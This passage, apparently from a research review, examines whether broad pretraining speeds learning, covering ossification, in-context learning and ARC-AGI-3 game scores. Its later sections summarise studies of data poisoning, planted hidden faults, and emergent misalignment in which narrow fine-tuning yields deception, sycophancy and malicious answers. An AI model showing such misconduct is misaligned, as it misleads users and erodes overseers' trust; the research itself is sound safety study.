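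A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. In each of 16 pairs, both copies trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy learned a new three-step task faster in every pair, by an average of 8.67 percentage points.

The models were small and played simple games, and they already knew the rewarded sequence before the experiment began. The result still counts against the idea that further training always makes a model harder to change. Developers also can't rely on current test scores to judge how quickly a model will learn, because on some tasks the copy with the lower score learned faster. Schulz suggests estimating learning speed from a short trial run or from the weights.

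### How these results fit with the benefits of pretraining

The evidence that pretraining saves data and the evidence that it does harm come mostly from different comparisons.

| Evidence | Parameters | Pretraining compared | New material | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer law | 1 billion | None and general text | 1 million characters of Python | Saves about 600 million characters |
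| Ossification | About 1 million | None and general text | Plentiful Python | Harm |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens | Repeated passages of invented facts | No change in the gain per exposure |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | 5 to 314 million | One cycle and many | 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese | Small gain in larger models, then decline |
| Springer and colleagues | 1 billion | 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens | Instruction data | Up to 3% worse |
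| Springer and colleagues | 7 billion | Up to 3 trillion tokens | Instruction data | No decline |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two results compare different lengths of pretraining. The transfer law compares a pretrained model with one without pretraining, while the overtraining experiments compare models pretrained for a long time with models pretrained for even longer. A 600-fold saving in data in the first comparison is consistent with a loss of a few percent in the second, because a model can lose a little adaptability late in pretraining and still learn far more from a small dataset than an untrained network would.

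Larger models seem to reach the harmful stage later, if they reach it at all. *EvoLM* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gains from fine-tuning depended more on a model's size than on the amount of pretraining data. Early training can have lasting effects on models with up to a billion parameters. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English. But they had also seen less English, so this doesn't prove they had become slower to learn it.

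Pretraining saves the most data when new material is scarce, whereas ossification appeared when it was plentiful. Light fine-tuning also tends to move the weights less. By Watts and colleagues' approximation, halving the distance the weights move cuts the damage to a quarter, so a few small updates should do little harm even to a fragile model, though a few large ones could still do a lot.

Developers have also been training small models for longer because they are cheap to run, and small models are the most exposed to overtraining. A large model that learns a new task from a small dataset is in the range where pretraining helps most. None of these experiments varied the breadth of pretraining while keeping its length fixed, so they can't show that breadth caused the harm.

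## Do more knowledgeable models learn faster within their context?

Overtraining and plasticity loss occur when further training changes a model's weights. Learning from the context doesn't change the weights, so new material can't overwrite old, and a heavily pretrained model might benefit from everything it has learned. Larger models do learn more from their context in some ways, and the newest ones work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, but it is much less clear that broad pretraining is the reason.

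### Choosing among possible tasks

Many researchers treat in-context learning as a kind of inference. In pretraining, a model learns to continue many kinds of text, such as recipes, legal citations and lists of capital cities. A prompt that opens with a few examples could belong to several of these kinds. Each example fits some kinds better than others, so the model gives those more weight and bases its next prediction mostly on them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, specifies how far each example should shift the weights. The weight a kind of text has before any examples is its prior.

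Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this account into a formula for how predictions improve with the number of examples. In its simplest form, it compares the right task with all the wrong ones together. After *n* examples, the odds on the right task are

w / (1 − w) = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(K*n*)

Here w is the current weight on the right task and ρ is that task's prior. P⁺ is the probability of each example under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the wrong ones. K is the model's learning efficiency. If K is 2, one example shifts the weights as far as two would if K were 1. The model assigns the next example a probability of w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻, which rises towards P⁺ as w grows.

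Suppose a hospital writes its notes in an unusual format, and a user pastes several into the context. Each note is twice as probable under that format as under the alternatives, so when K is 1, the odds on the right format double with every note. The table shows how many notes, rounded up, the right format needs to reach a given weight.

| | 50% weight | 90% weight | 99% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
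| Prior of 1%, K = 1 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Prior of 10%, K = 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Prior of 1%, K = 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

A likelier prior saves about three and a half notes, whichever target we choose. This is only a head start, because the first two models improve identically from any given weight onward. Doubling K instead halves the number of notes, so the saving grows with the target, which is faster learning in the strict sense. Knowledge could also produce this faster learning. A model that understood the format well enough to make each note four times as probable under it, rather than twice, would need exactly as many notes as the last row shows.

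Pretraining on more subjects gives a model more candidate tasks, which should make the right one slightly harder to pick out. A model that spreads its weight evenly over 100 formats needs 10 notes to put 90% of it on the right one, and with 200 formats it needs 11. Leaving the right format out of pretraining is far worse, because a prior of zero stays at zero however many notes the user supplies. A real model may still be able to learn a missing format if it can combine parts of tasks it knows. This account describes recognizing a familiar task better than learning a new one, a distinction that Pan and colleagues drew.

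Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small networks that they trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random generators each produced an equal share of the text, so the correct priors were equal. The priors they estimated from the networks' behaviour were roughly equal too. Longer examples, which carry more information, gave a higher K. When they fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest more accurately than three rival formulas did.

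On seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, however, the rival formulas fitted about as well. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their formula is still useful for separating a head start from faster learning, even if the models aren't Bayesian learners.

### What changes with model size

The early evidence came from comparing models of different sizes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) measured prediction error at each position in a text. The error fell as models read more of the text, and it fell sooner in larger models, which suggests that they need less text to detect a pattern. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) gave models examples that contradicted what they knew, such as positive film reviews labelled negative. Large models could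 follow the examples, while small ones largely kept to the labels' usual meanings.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that greater size also has a drawback. They gave seven Cerebras-GPT models factual statements to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", and placed a sentence or a single word in front of each. They measured how much the added text raised the model's logit for a wrong answer (a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability).

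A false statement, for example that the capital of Germany is Munich, raised the wrong answer's logit by an average of 9.69 in the smallest model, which has 111 million parameters, but only 2.30 in the largest, which has 13 billion. Random words, such as "Calculator" placed before the question, raised their own logits more in larger models, by an average of 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. According to the fitted curves, doubling a model's size reduces the effect of a false statement by about 20% and increases the effect of a random word by about 16%.

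Kukreja and colleagues suggest that as models grow, they tend more strongly both to copy from the context and to reject content that conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word conflicts with no stored knowledge, so only the tendency to copy affects it. The researchers measured only the models' outputs, not their internal workings, so this remains a plausible interpretation.

Model size alone can produce this split, since it also appeared among the Pythia models, which all trained on the same text. The Cerebras-GPT results couldn't establish this because the larger models also trained on more text. Like the work of Kaplan and Wei, neither set of results isolates the effect of pretraining breadth.

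Large models may have resisted the false statements but learned from the mislabelled reviews because they saw only one false statement at a time and many reviews. A model that is nearly certain of Berlin gives Munich a tiny probability, and one sentence barely changes that, but a run of consistently mislabelled reviews can outweigh even a strong prior. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks. If it is right, models learn material that contradicts their knowledge more slowly but can still learn it, much as Brod found that people learn a fact more slowly when it requires them to reorganise what they know.

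### Unfamiliar games without instructions

A stricter test gives the model something it cannot already know. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short puzzle games built to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and introduces how it works, and later levels combine rules the player has had to discover.

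The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers avoided making them resemble existing video games. Except for some opening levels, the designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

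The score for a level is

(actions taken by a typical successful person / actions taken by the model)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the human figure on one level can offset a weak score on another in the same game. To limit costs, testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of the game a model needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

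ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested 458 members of the public, as described in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished that level. In the 25 public games, participants completed 145 of their 342 attempts, or about 42%. A model that scores 100% is therefore about as efficient as a typical person who succeeds, and more reliable than a typical person.

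When the benchmark launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By July, the best verified score was only 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the jump that followed in September, and Faisal (2026) gives the scores published in December in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the scores below are for games that ARC Prize does not make public.

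| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from these two changes with GPT-5.6, without any change to its weights.

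For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the provider's setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. With the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A low score can therefore mean that a model lost track of what it had learned rather than that it learned slowly.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, in a run with the provider's setup that scored 98.6%. Once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

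The model's notes suggest how it did this. It reduced each game to a short list of objects, positions and rules, in a notation it made up as it went along. One plan was to extend the first mechanism to length 3, retract the second to length 2, then shorten the first to length 1. A model that can state the rules this compactly can plan several moves ahead without testing each one.

People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

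The ability also appears outside the largest companies' models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open Qwen model that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests ideas about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Because Frieder built it for this benchmark, the score reflects human design as well as the model's ability to learn.

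These results show that current models can learn new rules very quickly from experience in their context. They can also infer a game's objective when no instructions state it, but a model can infer a goal without still holding it after the game ends.

### Why the scores don't settle the question of breadth

Nobody varied the pretraining, and a comparison of commercial models can't separate its effects from those of size or later training in reasoning.

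Knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or case law is unlikely to explain success in these games, because they have no words and their rules are deliberately unfamiliar. Success suggests a more general skill at forming and testing hypotheses. Broad pretraining may well support that skill, but other training could also supply it.

Results on the earlier benchmarks suggest that later training and reasoning before answering play a large role. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, asks the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models still did poorly on this benchmark in March 2026, despite years of growth in pretraining. Scores rose only when models began to adapt or reason at length during the test. Pretraining may be necessary for such reasoning, but on this evidence it isn't enough.

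Practice on similar puzzles is another possibility. When tested on an earlier benchmark in the series, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although the prompt had not explained which number stood for which colour. The benchmark's designers took this as a strong sign that the model's training had included such puzzles. Developers could also train models on large numbers of invented games. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits the value of such practice, but a model that had played a million other games might still do well at a new one. That would be a benefit of varied experience, though of a much more specific kind than pretraining on a broad range of text.

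### Learning without knowledge of the subject

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences and no text. Each sequence was generated by a different random system of 8 to 32 interacting parts. Each part updated its state from the states of others, and the combined state of eight parts determined the next symbol. Since no system appeared twice, memorising one didn't help, and the network could predict a sequence only by working out from its opening what kind of system was producing it. If in-context learning depended on knowledge of the subject, this network should learn almost nothing from a page of English.

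The researchers then froze the network's weights and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. They measured its uncertainty in bits per byte, where 8 means guessing at random among the 256 possible values. After a million bytes of context, its uncertainty had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The same network learned from lists of numerals to continue a count and to judge which of two three-digit numbers was larger. It was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. It also compressed computer code, proteins and piano music better than standard compression programs did.

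A model evidently doesn't need to know a subject to learn about it from context, but this network learned slowly. Even after a million bytes of text, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted Wikipedia less well than modern language models do. On the Bayesian account, its prior covered a vast range of possible sources and put very little weight on anything like English, so it needed a lot of evidence, most of which a model trained on English would already have.

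The artificial data wasn't wholly independent of language either, although it contained no real text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed the random systems to share some statistical features with real text, such as a few very common symbols and many rare ones. They also chose the training configuration based on how well the resulting network predicted natural language.

Other small systems can do well on unfamiliar puzzles without broad pretraining. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game benchmark. The previous year's winning entry scored 24.03%, though on a different set of puzzles.

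Broad knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model learns well from examples. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models label new rows in a table after seeing labelled ones, where a label might be whether a patient has a disease. It reports that general-purpose models typically stop improving after a handful of labelled rows, even when hundreds more are available. A random forest, a standard statistical method with no prior information about medicine or finance, keeps improving as it receives more rows.

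The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model further on about three million artificial tasks of this kind. It first learned to copy a random forest's answers, then learned from the correct labels. On real tables it had never trained on, its accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024, and came within about 2% of a random forest's. With many examples, it beat general-purpose models, including GPT-5-mini, by around 15% on average. Its general knowledge stayed about the same, so the improvement came from practice at learning from tables rather than from knowing more about the world.

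The researchers withheld the column names in this test, so models had little chance to use what they knew about subjects such as blood pressure or interest rates. With the names included, a knowledgeable model might need fewer rows, because it would have a good idea of which columns mattered. The finding also covers only tables, and only models from 2025, and the game scores show how quickly newer models have improved at other kinds of in-context learning. Still, the test separates knowledge about the world from practice at finding patterns in the context, though larger pretraining runs tend to provide both.

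### A comparison that would decide the question

To find out whether breadth speeds in-context learning, researchers would have to train models that differ only in breadth, with the same size, number of training tokens, later training and information kept between turns. They could build on the work of Arora and colleagues, who knew exactly which generators had produced their networks' training text. One network could learn from 5 generators, another from 50 and another from 500.

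All the networks would then be tested on generators that none of them had been trained on. Some should closely resemble the training material and others should break its usual patterns, since knowledge may help with the first kind and hinder with the second. Training another network only on the generators most similar to the test ones would help check whether the relevance of the training material explains any benefit. Shi and colleagues ran a similar check with their robots.

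Scores after every example would be more useful than a final score, because they could separate a better prior from faster learning. The test should also compare models that start at the same level of performance, because fitting a curve to the scores may not be enough to distinguish the two reliably.

Spreading a fixed amount of training over more generators leaves less for each, as in Meng and colleagues' experiments, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with more total training. The networks must also be big enough to learn in context, and the one- and two-layer networks in Arora and colleagues' experiments were too small.

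Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used a new source for every sequence, which is the most variety possible. Training the same network on 150 billion tokens from only 100 sources, then 10,000, then a million, would measure how much of its ability to learn an unfamiliar language came from that variety.

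## Are goals picked up as quickly as skills?

A goal that a model infers from a game may not last beyond the game. For safety, it matters more how little training it takes to change a model's preferences across conversations, and whether models that learn skills from few examples also acquire new goals from few examples.

### How to tell that a model has a new goal

A developer can measure a skill with one kind of test, such as asking for 100 programs and counting how many work. Establishing that a model has a goal takes more than one kind of test, because a goal has to show up across different situations. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent that seemed to pursue a coin, but when they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and went to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training.

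Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on careless medical advice, and the model later gives someone careless advice about rewiring a lamp. The model may now have a broad tendency to put people at risk. Or it may have learned a careless style of answering, lost some of what it knew about wiring, or taken the question as a cue to play a role. Any of these would lower its score on a safety test.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts misconduct as a broad change only if the question and the bad content both lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and if the model hasn't simply become less capable. But most experiments on this subject measure single replies to short prompts. A pattern across many replies is evidence of a tendency, but weaker evidence that a model would pursue an outcome through a long task.

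### Larger models and small amounts of bad data

Early evidence came from research on data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters and found that a small number of harmful examples generally affected the larger models more.

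In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful. They compared each model's behaviour with its own behaviour before fine-tuning, so that a model that behaved worse from the start would not be mistaken for a faster learner. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data, and the trend was statistically significant for two of the three kinds of behaviour tested. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually easy to corrupt.

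This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from each mathematics problem. Bowen and colleagues also offer a different explanation, that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. They suggest testing whether larger models have the same speed advantage in learning harmless habits, which only general sample efficiency would predict. Both studies varied model size rather than the breadth of pretraining. They also mostly measured the kind of behaviour shown in the bad examples, so they show that models learn a behaviour quickly but provide little evidence about goals.

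Model size doesn't have the same effect at every stage of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that planting a hidden fault during pretraining took about the same number of bad documents in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, which evidently did little to weaken the effect of the bad documents.

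### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The model practised the same skill in both cases, so the apparent intention behind the code must have made the difference.

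Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common this is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted only the difference between the insecure and secure versions, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little.

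Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. GPT-4o, tested separately, also showed the effect. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and severity of misalignment was 0.67. It was 0.90 in a version of the experiment with reckless medical advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the first correlation depends on a few models with about 200 billion parameters or more, and may partly reflect differences between model families. Size is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same number of parameters and share their pretraining, but the finished model's score fell by an average of 3.7 points and the base model's by 1.8, so what happened after pretraining evidently matters too.

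The researchers also saved each model several times during fine-tuning. The table covers the seven runs in which misconduct appeared.

| Model | Last saved step without detectable misconduct, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
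| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered the task after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and the broad misconduct appeared later. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misconduct while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. These models needed less training to learn a narrow behaviour than to change their conduct broadly.

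That is some evidence that goals form more slowly than skills, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. All these models had presumably been trained on plenty of flawed code before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning mostly had to teach them when to produce it. Learning a skill that pretraining didn't cover could take much longer than shifting a model's behavior.

### Does the skill really come first?

The order depends on what the model is learning. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the sentence test. The misconduct appeared early, and stopping before it appeared always meant giving up more than a tenth of what the model would have learned of the task. Reckless health advice is already close to the harmful conduct the test measures, so neither could come much before the other. Even with code, the models in two runs became less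 truthful before they had learned much of the task, and one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, had learned none of it.

A later study suggests that the narrow and broad changes may grow together even when one becomes visible first. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about one subject and tested them on others. They compared the share of unsafe answers inside the training subject, p_in, with the share outside it, p_out, and found that

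Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and about 84% becomes 1). For each pair of subjects, α and β were roughly the same across models and training settings. Training for less time mostly moved a model back along the same line, so unsafe behaviour spread less mainly because the model had learned less of it.

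To see what such a line implies, suppose that α is −1.5 and β is 0.8.

| Unsafe answers inside the training subject | Unsafe answers outside it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 64% |

In this model, the narrow and broad behaviours both increase from the beginning, but the broad one is hard to detect until the narrow one is nearly complete, so an observer would conclude that the model learned the narrow one first. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a saved version as safe if its misconduct was not statistically significant, so their test could have missed a small early increase.

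Nadaf looked for such an increase at the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A first step towards insecure code made malicious answers to unrelated questions slightly more probable than a first step towards the same code in an educational setting did. The difference was only about 7% of an effect that both steps shared, and a first step towards ordinary friendly chat had a larger effect than either. The direction of the first step is therefore a poor warning sign on its own.

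*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that models usually misbehaved more as they fitted the narrow training data better. Varying the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the data equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

Changing which layers were trained worked better. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of each network, unsafe advice spread less from medicine to do-it-yourself projects than when they trained only the first three (β was 0.37 instead of 0.63). But sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained. Some tendencies can therefore spread to other subjects about as fast as a model learns them.

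### What one misalignment score hides

Estimates of how easily models change also depend on the test. Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. Most later studies reused some version of this test.

Domingues and colleagues replaced the single score with separate measures of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and giving dangerous information. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, then tested all 104 results on questions from outside the training subject. For each behaviour, they calculated

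Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time after fine-tuning. This measure is the normalised gain used in research on students, applied here to misconduct, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as much as a rise from 0% to 50%. The researchers therefore advise caution in interpreting the scores for deception, which was already common before fine-tuning.

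The original eight questions measured the overall amount of change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at identifying what had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Insecure code produced an average score of zero on the original questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18.

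If two models have the same score but one has become deceptive and the other discriminatory, they haven't acquired the same goal, and perhaps neither has acquired anything as unified as a goal. A real goal should increase the behaviours that serve it but not others.

The benchmark showed no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. Llama-3.3-70B changed more than most models, but a 14-billion-parameter model changed the most, and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters changed by almost the same amount. This doesn't directly contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation depended on models much larger than any in the benchmark. A simple size threshold is harder to defend, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with only half a billion parameters, using training data they designed for the purpose.

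Some of the measured changes may not be changes in conduct. The 14-billion-parameter model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect lost competence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in the length of the training replies largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

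### A ready-made character

One explanation for why training on insecure code affects a model's answers on other subjects is that pretraining has already given the model a general idea of a careless or malicious author, and that adopting this idea is easier than learning a narrow rule. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as selecting and refining one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) infers from this view that the assistant's values may come from fragments of many people's writing, including some that nobody intended to pass on.

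The choice between a broad character and a narrow rule resembles the choice between possible tasks in Arora and colleagues' account of in-context learning. Careless medical answers are equally likely to come from an author who is careless in general and from one who is careless only about medicine. If pretraining made the first author nine times as probable as the second, that ratio stays the same after any number of medical examples, because none of them favours either author. Only examples from other subjects could change it. Fine-tuning may not work like this, but if it does, a narrow dataset could give a model a broad character.

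Some evidence suggests that the broad lesson is easier to learn. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions to the same training data. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the broad one was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found internal features that resembled misaligned characters and could increase or reduce the misconduct.

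Nadaf looked for such a character in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as careful. Because the words of the reply were the same, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who seemed to be speaking. These differences overlapped by 51% on average across four unrelated subjects, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

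Nadaf then blocked this activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and broad misconduct fell from 27.7% of answers to none. Adding the activity to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong evidence that the broad change used something already in the model. However, blocking the activity also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not separate learning that behaviour from learning broad misconduct. The model had also already been post-trained, so some of what Nadaf found may not have come from pretraining.

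Good traits can generalize too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work in which training on specific good traits improved behavior on a variety of tests. Models can also pick up traits from examples that don't involve the assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories, and the assistant sometimes took on traits of the human characters.

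Harmful fine-tuning may switch a model to a darker character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also considers whether it damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. A model with this damage might behave badly without favouring any particular outcome.

### Closeness to the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a malicious character isn't needed to explain these results. On this account, fine-tuning changes a model's response to a prompt more if the model already represented that prompt as similar to the training data.

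Researchers fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, to test whether requests closer to the training data would get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity for the training prompts and for 822 ordinary user requests, and measured how far the activity for each request was from the centre of the activity for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored the harmfulness of the models' answers. Requests closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For the models' answers before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

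The headline figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 requests at a time and reported the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest. But the pattern held in all 12 combinations and in many other layers. The form of the training data also mattered. When the researchers turned medical advice into computer code without changing its content, or compared advice about insecure code with the code itself, the code version caused much less misconduct. Misconduct fell by an average of 52.5% across all their comparisons.

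Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data (an average correlation of −0.75 on a broader set of requests). In the instructed models, the average correlation was close to zero, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does not switch a model entirely to an evil character. But the instructed models differed widely, with a correlation of −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. The Olmo result is almost the same as after fine-tuning.

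Closeness to the training data explains the timing of the broad misconduct better than the selection of a general character does. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misconduct came early with medical training and late with training on code. We would expect this if the change spreads outwards from the training data, because medical advice is closer to questions about harm than code is. If fine-tuning simply selected a general character, the broad misconduct should appear together with the narrow behaviour, whatever the subject.

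The two explanations can both be partly right. How close two subjects are depends on how a model represents its inputs, and a shared idea of a reckless author could help bring them closer. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well it later behaved on different prompts. Both explanations predict a result like this. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on the fine-tuning data, because different datasets affected different prompts.

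### What broader pretraining would change

If fine-tuning selects a character the model already learned in pretraining, broader pretraining should make new goals easier to acquire. A model trained on more kinds of writing has more characters available and can predict how each would act in more situations. A few examples could then change its behavior broadly, for better or worse.

But cruder character traits seem to need very little pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for internal directions that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy in saved versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, and adding them to the finished assistant still changed its behaviour. Further pretraining continued to refine these directions,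 and a direction for humour had barely emerged by the end, so breadth may matter more for subtler traits.

If closeness matters more, broad pretraining could keep a harmful lesson within its subject, because the model may represent medicine, law and cooking as more distinct. It could also help the lesson spread, because the model may represent what careless advice has in common across all three. Before fine-tuning, researchers could compare the distances between representations of these subjects in models with broad and narrow pretraining.

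The kind of text may matter as much as its variety. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a partly trained version of the larger Olmo 3 model on different selections of text. Some selections led it to follow surface patterns on a simple test, others led it to apply the underlying rule, and randomly chosen text left it switching between the two. The experiment was small, used a single test, and did not involve harmful conduct.

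Earlier fine-tuning can also affect how widely a model applies a later lesson. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one task without special instructions made it apply a second lesson more widely, even though the second lesson came with an instruction that might have limited where it applied. If a company adapts a released model several times, the latest change could therefore affect the model's behavior more widely than the same change would have in the original model, even though the pretraining is identical.

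## Does alignment last when a knowledgeable model is trained further?

If a released model learns quickly, a few bad examples could undo the behaviour its developer trained into it. The data-poisoning experiments give this concern some support, because larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same data.

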